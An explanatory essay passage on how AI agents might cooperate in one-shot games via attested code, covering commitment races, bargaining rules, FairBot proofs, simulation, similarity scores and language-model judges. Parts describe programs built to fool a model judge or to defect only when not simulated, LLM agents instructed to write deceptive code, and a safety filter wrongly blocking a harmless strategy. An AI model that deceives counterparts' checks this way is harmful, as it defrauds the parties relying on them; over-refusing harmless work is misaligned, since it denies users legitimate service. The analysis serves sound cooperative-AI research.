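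DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains why an agent might refuse to look at the other side's program before choosing its own. Suppose the companies register their programs on a trusted server, where company 2 can look up company 1's program before choosing. Looking would let company 2 avoid a mismatch. But company 1's program could contain a clause that insists on A if company 2 has looked and offers the coin if it hasn't. Company 1 has a reason to include the clause, because a company that looks first probably means to adapt to what it finds. Company 2 may then prefer to choose blindly and risk a clash. A program that lowers its demands whenever it detects a clash can be exploited in a similar way, because the other side can demand more from it.

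One objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to be early could make them commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself far more easily than a person can, by changing its own code.

A more constructive reply is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose company 1 considers the coin fair but company 2 insists on B. Company 1 could install B and run it at 66 percent of meetings, chosen at random. Company 2 would then average 1.98, slightly less than the 2 it would get from the coin, so it would gain nothing by insisting on B. Company 1 would average 0.66, compared with 0 if it always refused.

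*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) objects that this policy deters company 2 only if company 2 takes it into account. Like company 1, company 2 may have committed without looking, to avoid being influenced. The policy would solve the problem if nearly everyone adopted it, but DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect that. Capable agents can reason differently about bargaining because they have met different opponents and expect to meet different ones.

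Another suggestion is that agents needn't rush to commit if they can later act as a wiser version of their past selves would have wanted. DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent careless mistakes, such as failing to think of the coin. But two such agents could still clash if each refused to let the other's demands affect its own.

These arguments are theoretical, and they apply to some situations much better than others. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and thinks concern for reputation usually prevents them when the stakes are low. DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Two delivery companies that meet 300 times and can reinstall their software have much less reason to race to commit than agents that meet once and can't revise their choices.

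### The Nash bargaining solution

The companies might avoid the dispute by agreeing on a rule for dividing the gains before they look at particular programs. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the companies' payoffs from the deal and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they would get without one. In the example, both *d*₁ and *d*₂ are 0. A and B each give a product of 3, while a fair coin gives 2 × 2 = 4. No other weighting of the coin does better, so the rule picks the fair coin.

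Each company can work this out alone, but they will reach the same answer only if they use the same numbers. Suppose company 1 can get 1 per meeting from another partner. Then *d*₁ is 1, and the product is highest when the coin lands on A three quarters of the time. Company 1 now averages 2.5 and company 2 averages 1.5. A company therefore gains by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal. Attestation can't expose the exaggeration, because it identifies the code an agent runs, not what a deal is worth to its owner.

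The rule therefore works only if the companies already agree on the rule itself, on both sides' payoffs with and without a deal, and on the exact program that carries out the result. If they calculate the same coin but write different programs for it, they still get 0.

### When ideas of fairness differ

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows why agreeing on the rule may be the hardest part. Every rule that treats the players impartially picks the fair coin in a symmetric game like the one above, but reasonable rules can pick different deals when the game is asymmetric.

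In their example, one option gives the two parties 4 and 1, the other gives them 2 and 2, and a mismatch gives them nothing. Suppose the first option is now program A and the second is program B.

| Rule | Choice | Company 1 gets | Company 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | A | 4 | 1 |
| Most for the worse-off company | B | 2 | 2 |
| Highest Nash product | Fair coin | 3 | 1.5 |

If company 1 follows the highest-total rule and company 2 tries to help whoever is worse off, they run different programs and both get 0. Neither is trying to take advantage of the other, and each could defend its choice as fair.

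Stastny and colleagues also tested this with learning agents in a simple grid game. The agents had to work together to collect some coins, which gave one agent a larger reward than the other. Some agents learned to maximise the total payoff, and others also learned to avoid inequality. A score of 1 meant the best possible result by at least one of these standards, and 0 meant that cooperation had failed.

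Pairs that shared a standard scored 0.82 or 0.95. Pairs with different standards scored 0.92 in one arrangement but only 0.12 when the agents swapped places. Agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. When at least one agent in a pair could follow either standard, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. The experiment shows that agents designed to cooperate can fail badly because they disagree about what is fair, but it didn't involve code matching, and one small game can't show how common such failures would be.

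DiGiovanni discusses a way for such agents to compromise, suggested by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Each side starts with the deal it considers fair, say 100 each, and then offers deals that are worse for both, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98. The two sides settle where their offers meet. Neither gains by misrepresenting what it considers fair, because every further concession leaves the other side worse off too.

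The procedure can work even if the two sides disagree about what is fair, but both have to accept it. DiGiovanni points out that one side may refuse if it expects its opponent to back down from a damaging fight. It may worry that ruling out the fight will encourage the opponent to demand more.

### Lists that accept several programs

The flexible agents in the grid game suggest a simpler remedy for the delivery companies. Each company could list every standard program it is willing to run. Both would install the same small "chooser", and each agent's signed report would include its company's list. The chooser would work like this:

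```
common = programs on both my list and the counterpart's list
if common is empty: defect
else: run the program that the tie-break picks from common
```

The companies can disagree about whether A or B is better, but they need to agree in advance on the chooser, including its tie-break, and on the exact bytes of every program they might list.

But a company may still do better with a short list. Suppose the payoffs are again symmetric, at 3 and 1, and a fair coin breaks ties.

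| | Company 2 lists only B | Company 2 lists A and B |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 lists only A** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Company 1 lists A and B** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If company 2 lists both programs, company 1 gets 3 by listing only A, but 2 by listing both. If company 2 lists only B, company 1 needs B on its list to get anything. In the mixed equilibrium, each company lists only its preferred program half the time. Their lists have no program in common in 25 percent of meetings, and each company averages 1.5. That is twice the 0.75 they averaged without lists, but less than the 2 they would get if they always listed both programs.

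Stastny and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff that no policy can fully escape. An agent that accepts more standards reaches agreement with more counterparts but is easier to exploit, because a counterpart that accepts only one standard will get its way.

The tie-break also affects which programs the companies list. Suppose it picks the program with the smaller measurement, which is A. Company 1 can now safely list both programs, because it gets 3 if company 2 also lists both, and 1 instead of 0 if company 2 lists only B. Company 2 can foresee this and may list only B, which gives company 2 3 and company 1 only 1, even though the tie-break seemed to favour company 1.

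DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing a tie-break creates no new conflict, because the players can change their lists to reach the same results under any tie-break. That is true if the lists can include the coin program, but if they can include only A and B, a tie-break that always picks A rules out the even split.

### A fallback for when demands clash

In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider people who send representatives to play a game for them. They ask whether these people can jointly change their instructions so that nobody ends up worse off, however the representatives would otherwise have played. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, where a Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. For example, two countries about to fight over some land could instead hold a lottery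 that gives each the same chance of getting the land as the war would, without the fighting.

For the delivery companies, suppose a third program, C, uses a plain format that neither company likes. Converting to it costs each company 1, so a match on C pays 1 and 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues, whose scheduling game includes a similar third option, propose "renegotiation programs". The companies could build one as a wrapper around whatever each would have run anyway:

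```
if the counterpart doesn't have a wrapper: run my usual program
else if our usual programs would match: run them
else if we both name the same fallback: run the fallback
else: run my usual program
```

If company 1 insists on A and company 2 insists on B, the wrappers switch both to C, and each company gets 1 instead of 0. If their usual choices match, nothing changes. In the original mixed equilibrium, the fallback would raise each company's average from 0.75 to 1.375 if neither changes how often it insists on its own program.

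The companies don't need a shared idea of fairness for this, as the Center on Long-Term Risk emphasises, but they need compatible wrappers and the same fallback. They could disagree about the fallback too. Company 1 might propose "if we clash, run A", which also gives both companies more than 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve this by having each side name a set of acceptable fallbacks instead of one. Company 1 accepts any fallback that gives company 2 at most 1, and company 2 accepts any that gives company 1 at most 1. Both sets include C, the best fallback they have in common. Company 1 risks little by adding C, because company 2 gets no more from C than from giving in and running A. If company 1 added the coin, company 2 could refuse A and hold out for the 2 it would get from the coin.

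Under certain assumptions, each player will provably be willing to use a program of this kind. Each then gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive from any efficient deal, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. Here that payoff is 1, which is what a player gets from giving in. A company's set may have to depend on the other company's set, so that C doesn't displace a better deal they would otherwise have reached.

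The proof assumes that the programs can read each other and recognise a shared template, that everyone knows the payoffs, and that each player is certain the other won't punish it for accepting a fallback. Even with many rounds of renegotiation, the players may end up with barely more than this minimum.

A fallback can also make the companies more stubborn. Suppose they use the lists from the previous example, with a fair coin as the tie-break, but add a fallback for when the lists don't overlap. The table shows the equilibrium in which both companies behave alike.

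| Fallback pays each company | Chance that a company lists only its own program | Share of meetings that need the fallback | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 44% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A better fallback reduces what a company loses by insisting on its own program, so both companies insist more often and get less on average. The fallback is safe only if the companies make the same demands they would have made without it.

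The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, as when insured people take more risks, and expects agents to accept a fallback only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. It is considering two versions of that condition. In the first, an agent's demands must not depend on whether its counterpart takes part, which the companies could check by reading the attested code. The second, that demands must not depend on whether the agent *expects* its counterpart to take part, is much harder to check. Company 1 may have shortened its list before the hardware measured anything, and company 2 can't learn from any attestation what the list would otherwise have been.

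## Would a looser test than an exact match do better?

The clique-bot rejects every program except its own, and shared templates, wrappers and choosers are all attempts to work around that limitation. An agent could instead test what the other program does. It could look for a proof that the program will cooperate, run the program to see whether it does, measure how much the two programs differ, or ask a language model to read the code.

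These tests still need attestation, because Company 2 could hand over the code of an honest agent and run a different agent. Company 1's agent therefore has to measure the code it receives and check that the measurement matches the attested one before testing the code.

### Proving that the other side will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues proposed a program called FairBot, which works like this:

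```
search for a proof that my counterpart will cooperate with me
if I find one: cooperate
else: defect
```

Suppose each delivery company writes its own FairBot, in its own programming language. Each program will cooperate only if the other does, so it seems that they could just as easily both defect. In fact they both cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for writing proofs. If a system can prove "if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true", the theorem guarantees that it can also prove *S* itself. The argument goes as follows:

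1. If there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 will find it and cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates, FairBot 1 will find it and cooperate.
3. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
4. The formal system can derive step 3 from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate.

Each program finds its proof, and each company gets 2.

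Correcting a spelling mistake or adding a blank line doesn't affect this argument. It also holds when two FairBots use different formal systems, as long as the systems have enough in common. If its formal system proves only true statements, FairBot also never gets −1, because it cooperates only after proving that its counterpart will.

Barasz and colleagues mainly criticize FairBot for cooperating with programs that always cooperate, which earns it a payoff of 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Their second program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its counterpart would defect against a program that always defects. In 2022 Critch, Dennis and Russell described a variant called CIMCIC, which needs to prove only that *if* it cooperates, its counterpart will too.

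Whether a program requires proof before cooperating or before defecting matters a lot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that FairBot exploits a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its counterpart will defect. FairBot gets 3 and the other program gets −1. Each program is the other with the words "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Swapping the words in a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

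A real program can't search for ever, so Duclaux and colleagues studied a FairBot that considers only proofs up to a certain length. It still cooperates with its own copies if the limit is high enough, but it may defect against some honest programs. Suppose company 2's agent cooperates unless it finds a proof that its counterpart is a particular program, *Z*. FairBot isn't *Z*, so the search fails and company 2's agent cooperates. But FairBot would have to prove that the search will fail before it could cooperate, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the limit. If it doesn't, FairBot defects and company 2 gets −1. For the same reason, nobody knows whether a PrudentBot with a length limit cooperates even with its own copies.

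Trying every proof up to the limit would take far too long, so instead of running the searches, Duclaux and colleagues proved how they would turn out. Their proofs fill about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. AI agents wrote most of it in about two months. The proofs settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, each only a few lines long. Further pairings should take less work, since about 96,000 of those lines prove one general result that other proofs can reuse. Agents built on neural networks are much harder to analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that proving anything about a large network's output may be difficult or impossible.

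### Running the other side's program

An agent that can't prove what a program will do may still be able to run it. The obvious rule is to simulate the counterpart and copy its action, but two agents with this rule would simulate each other for ever. Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) solves this by adding a small chance, *ε*, of cooperating without looking:

```
with probability ε: cooperate
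otherwise: run my counterpart's program against me, and copy its action
```

This program is called the grounded FairBot. If both companies run it with *ε* = 0.1, company 1's agent usually simulates company 2's, which usually simulates company 1's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 10 percent chance of ending it, so the chain is ten programs long on average. The last program cooperates and every program before it copies that action, so both companies get 2.

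The random cooperation costs something against a program that always defects:

| *ε* | Programs run, on average | Company 1's payoff against a defector | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

A counterpart that cooperates with probability *q* gets

3*ε* + (2 − 3*ε*)*q*,

which rises with *q* as long as *ε* is below two thirds. Up to that point, nobody can do better against the grounded FairBot than by cooperating.

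This test tolerates any change to the code that leaves the program's behaviour the same. It also works on programs that nobody understands, including neural networks. But company 2 has to supply everything its agent needs to run, including any model weights and prompts, and company 1 has to run it all at every meeting. If one run takes five seconds, ten runs take 50 seconds. With *ε* = 0.1, about 4 percent of chains are longer than 30 programs.

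A program can cheat if it can tell a simulation from a real meeting. In the theory it can't, because it receives the same input in both. On secure hardware, a real agent can ask the processor for a signed report, and a simulated agent may not get a valid one. Company 2 could write a program that defects if it gets a valid report and cooperates otherwise. Company 1's agent would see it cooperate in the simulation, copy that action, and get −1. To prevent this, company 1 would have to forge a valid-looking report for the simulated program, and attestation is designed to make that difficult.

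Another problem is that the number of simulations can grow without limit in larger groups. If three companies use this rule and each agent simulates both of the others, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average when *ε* is 0.1. Picking one company at random to simulate doesn't always help, because if company 1 sees company 2 defect, it can't tell whether company 2 is cheating or punishing company 3.

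*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to decide how many rounds to simulate, then passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so that they run fewer rounds and the process ends. Such programs can sustain any deal that gives every player more than its minimax payoff, but without a shared list they can't sustain some of the deals in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

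### Which of these programs cooperate with one another?

If each kind of program cooperated only with its own kind, companies would still be divided into cliques. The four compatible programs from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (FairBot, PrudentBot, CIMCIC and the grounded FairBot) avoid this, since in suitable versions every pair of them is an equilibrium.

When FairBot meets the grounded FairBot, for example:

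1. If FairBot cooperates, so does the grounded FairBot, which either cooperates at random or copies FairBot.
2. If there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates.
3. So if there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The table shows the payoff to the company running the program in each row, with *ε* = 0.1. CIMCIC would have the same results as FairBot.

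| | Clique-bot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Grounded FairBot | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clique-bot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **PrudentBot** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Grounded FairBot** | −0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.1 |

PrudentBot's results depend on how often it requires an opponent to defect against a constant defector. The grounded FairBot does so only 90 percent of the time, so PrudentBot rejects it if the requirement is 95 percent. PrudentBot then gets a payoff of 0.3, and the grounded FairBot gets −0.1.

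For companies that update at different times, this is a big improvement on exact matching. A company could install a new version of FairBot, or even replace it with the grounded kind, and keep cooperating. However, the proofs mostly ignore the limit on how long a program can search. That limit makes little difference to FairBot, but it puts PrudentBot's 2s in doubt.

Duclaux and colleagues also studied which programs spread when companies copy whichever one earns the most. They used the eight programs from their experiment on partial information: FairBot with a length limit, its word-swapped opposite, four programs that simulate their counterparts, one that always cooperates, and one that always defects. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of each program. All of them ended in full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one. When they added two programs that each defect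 against one particular target, which is FairBot for one of the two, 97.5 percent of populations still reached full cooperation. The results of some pairings depend on the open question about proof lengths, and under the opposite assumption the original eight programs reached full cooperation in 95.9 percent of cases.

None of the eight programs was a clique-bot, and adding one could change which program wins. FairBot and a clique-bot defect against each other, so they compete as Red and Blue did, and whichever starts with more than half the population takes over. In a population of FairBots and unconditional cooperators, a newly arrived clique-bot could spread only if the unconditional cooperators made up more than two thirds. The experiment is good evidence that FairBot can displace defectors, but it doesn't show that it could displace an established clique.

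### Measuring how similar two programs are

*Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn only a score for how different they are from each other. A simple rule is to cooperate if the score is below some threshold.

Suppose a shared program gives both companies' agents the same 200 invented requests and counts how often they respond differently. Company 2 has just installed an update, and the agents differ on three requests. If the threshold is ten differences, both cooperate and each company gets 2, whereas with exact matching each would get 0.

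The score doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose both agents see the same score, and it wrongly exceeds the threshold for a fraction *f* of honest pairs. An honest company then averages 2(1 − *f*). If the score catches a constant defector with probability *c*, the defector averages 3(1 − *c*). Honesty pays better if

*c* > (1 + 2*f*)/3.

The score has to detect a defector only a little more than a third of the time with no false alarms, and more than 40 percent of the time with 10 percent false alarms.

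Like any test on practice requests, though, the score misses an agent that defects only in real meetings, giving it zero, the same as an identical copy. To deter cheating, the score has to pick up every change that makes defection more likely, so there can be none of the undetectable deviations that made a bare measurement worthless. If a program defects in a share *x* of its meetings and there are no false alarms, the probability of detecting it must be above *x*/(2 + *x*), or about 5 percent for a program that defects one time in ten.

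The score could compare the code instead of the behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues tried both in their experiment on partial information. For programs that required at least 50 percent confidence in their opponent to cooperate, full cooperation became possible at an information level of 0.07 with code comparison and 0.14 with behaviour comparison. But a one-character change can turn a cooperator into a defector while barely affecting a score based on code.

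Either kind of score takes little computation compared with a proof search. Comparing code takes almost no time, and using 200 test requests means running each agent 200 times. The companies have to use the same score, or one agent's test may show a match when the other's doesn't.

### Asking a language model to read the program

A language model can judge unfamiliar code without a formal proof or a simulation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested twelve models on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models predicted from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to check the predictions.

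They also removed comments and disguised names, so that a model couldn't rely on a label such as "TitForTat". The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with the programs' names hidden and 84 percent with every name in the code scrambled. Asking models to reason step by step helped a lot, raising one small model's accuracy from 40 to 80 percent. Models made more mistakes on programs that use random numbers. All twelve models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

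As a rough illustration, suppose both delivery companies use a model that recognises an honest partner 88 percent of the time. Each company then averages 1.76 per meeting. Clique-bots do worse than that if they are mismatched more than 12 percent of the time. With weekly updates that each take up to a week to install, they average 1.33.

The comparison changes if some companies write programs to fool the model. Against such a program, a clique-bot gets 0, but an agent that trusts the model gets −1. With those weekly updates, exact matching becomes the better choice once about 30 percent of counterparts run a program that fools the model. A company gets 3 from fooling the model and 1.76 from being honest, so it has a reason to find such a program. The 239 programs in the test were not written to deceive, so 88 percent is a poor guide to how a model would do against programs that were.

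Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play one another. Each agent rewrote its program over ten stages after seeing its opponent's previous version. Some agents aimed only for a high score, some also had to avoid deception, and some had instructions to deceive when it helped. Only the deceptive agents often wrote code mainly to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The agents that had to avoid deception lost a moderate amount to the other two types.

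That is encouraging, but each program played ten rounds against the same opponent. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon learned to respond to past moves, and their programs read the other side's code less after the first stage. Two delivery agents that meet once have no past moves to respond to.

Glass replaced code with plain English. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each player's strategy is a short document. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can split them equally or keep them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Glass wrote nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge all 81 pairings, including each strategy with itself.

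Mirror, which shares if the other player would share with it, scored highest at 59.1, against 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. A player in this game gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, compared with three times for the delivery companies. When Glass varied that ratio, conditional strategies such as Mirror still dominated at three to one.

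When two other models judged the same 81 pairings, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decisions on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. The disagreements concerned vague standards, such as whether a strategy that shares with "intelligent" players follows a norm of reciprocity. Claude Fable 5's safety filters also wrongly flagged one harmless strategy as a cybersecurity risk and blocked eight rounds, so an older model judged those rounds instead. A delivery agent whose judge refused to answer would presumably defect.

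High agreement doesn't guarantee that the judges are hard to fool. Glass's strategies state their rules openly, and the tournament banned secret handshakes. Players also can't publish one strategy and run another, because the document is the strategy. The delivery companies would still need attestation to rule that out.

The companies would also need to agree on which model to use as the judge. When Mirror meets Mirror, "both share" and "both take" fit the documents equally well. The judge chose sharing because reciprocal strategies usually have a cooperative purpose. Löb's theorem proves that two FairBots will cooperate, but sharing between two Mirrors depends on the judge interpreting them generously. If the companies use different judges, one company's agent may share while the other's takes.

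### Attesting a property instead of a hash

The hardware itself could support a looser test. In 2004 Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed "semantic remote attestation", in which the hardware measures only a small virtual machine, a program that runs other programs. The virtual machine then inspects or restricts the program running inside it and reports what that program can do. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed "property-based attestation" the same year. They worried that hash checks would fail after every update and would let service providers shut out rival operating systems. In one version of their proposal, a trusted party certifies that certain configurations have a property, and a machine proves it has the property without revealing its exact software.

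Both delivery companies could run such a virtual machine with different agents inside. They would still have to recognise each other's virtual machine by its hash, but the virtual machine should change much less often than the agents. If it changes once a year and each company takes up to a week to install the new version, they are mismatched for about 0.6 percent of the time. With weekly updates to the agents, the figure was 33 percent.

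Rice's theorem implies that no checker can decide for every program whether it will cooperate. A checker has to test for something simpler and accept some mistakes. For example, the programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* check whether another program reads private random numbers, because no program can always determine whether another's action depends on them. A program that reads the numbers but ignores them wrongly fails this test.

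A property can also be too weak. An agent that sends false forecasts may satisfy the property "This agent never passes forecasts to a third party", so somebody still has to choose the right property.

### Testing each version once

The companies can test each version carefully when it comes out and add its hash to a list if it passes. When their agents meet, the companies only need to compare hashes, which is fast. Whoever does the test has to connect the result to the exact measurement, for example by signing "the program with measurement *m* follows rule *R*".

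*R* has to work for programs that don't exist yet. It could be Decent's rule for accepting a partner:

*Cooperate if the counterpart's measurement is on the shared list and its list is the same as mine. Otherwise defect.*

The list is outside the measured code, so the rule stays the same as the list grows. An update then works like this:

1. Company 2 publishes the new version's source code, with either a proof or an auditor's signed statement that it follows *R*.
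2. The other companies build the code, confirm its measurement and check the proof or signature.
3. Everyone adds the measurement to the list.
4. Company 2 starts the new version. At each meeting, the agents compare only measurements and lists.

If every program on the list follows *R*, the old and new versions cooperate without any change to the old version's code. A company that adds the measurement late gets 0 rather than −1 until it does so.

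This also answers part of Barasz and colleagues' objection that lists require somebody to do all the reasoning outside the program. The reasoning still happens outside, but the other companies can check it before relying on the list.

Testing each version once and sharing the results can save a lot of testing. If a version lasts for 300 meetings, a one-hour test adds only 12 seconds per meeting. If 20 companies each release one version a month and share their results, they need 20 tests a month, rather than the 380 they would need if each company tested every other company's version itself.

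The most obvious risk is that a looser test will pass a bad program. The other companies then lose 1 at every meeting with that program until somebody removes it. Company 2 could also keep submitting slightly different cheating programs. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past an auditor, the chance that at least one of 100 does is about 63 percent. The auditor could charge for each attempt or ban companies that submit cheating programs.

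A proof doesn't have this weakness, because a sound checker won't accept a false statement however often someone resubmits it. A proof also gives nobody the power over approval that a signing key gives its holder. Lean's checker treats a proof the same way whether a person, an AI or a rival company wrote it, so every company can run the check itself.

People still have to check that the proof is about the right thing. All of Duclaux and colleagues' results rest on ten basic definitions that a reader has to check and accept. Even experts can misjudge a short rule. Critch, Dennis and Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my counterpart will defect", and stated that it would cooperate with a constant cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone. If the statement has a proof, the program defects, so "if I cooperate" is false and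 the statement is automatically true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore always exists. If an auditor had approved this program from its description, the company using it would have got 0 from honest partners the company expected to cooperate with.

For an agent built on a language model, the proof would probably need to cover only the ordinary code that applies *R*. The model could handle other jobs, such as deciding which forecasts to ask for, as long as it couldn't override the rule. Even then, company 2 could give its agent false figures.

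Slow tests also delay urgent patches. If an audit takes three days, company 1 must again choose between accepting a flawed version and refusing to cooperate. The companies can shorten the wait by keeping the code that applies *R* separate from the rest. A patch to the forecasting code would still change the measurement, but a computer could quickly confirm that the part with the proof hadn't changed. Somebody would still have to check that the patched code couldn't interfere with that part.
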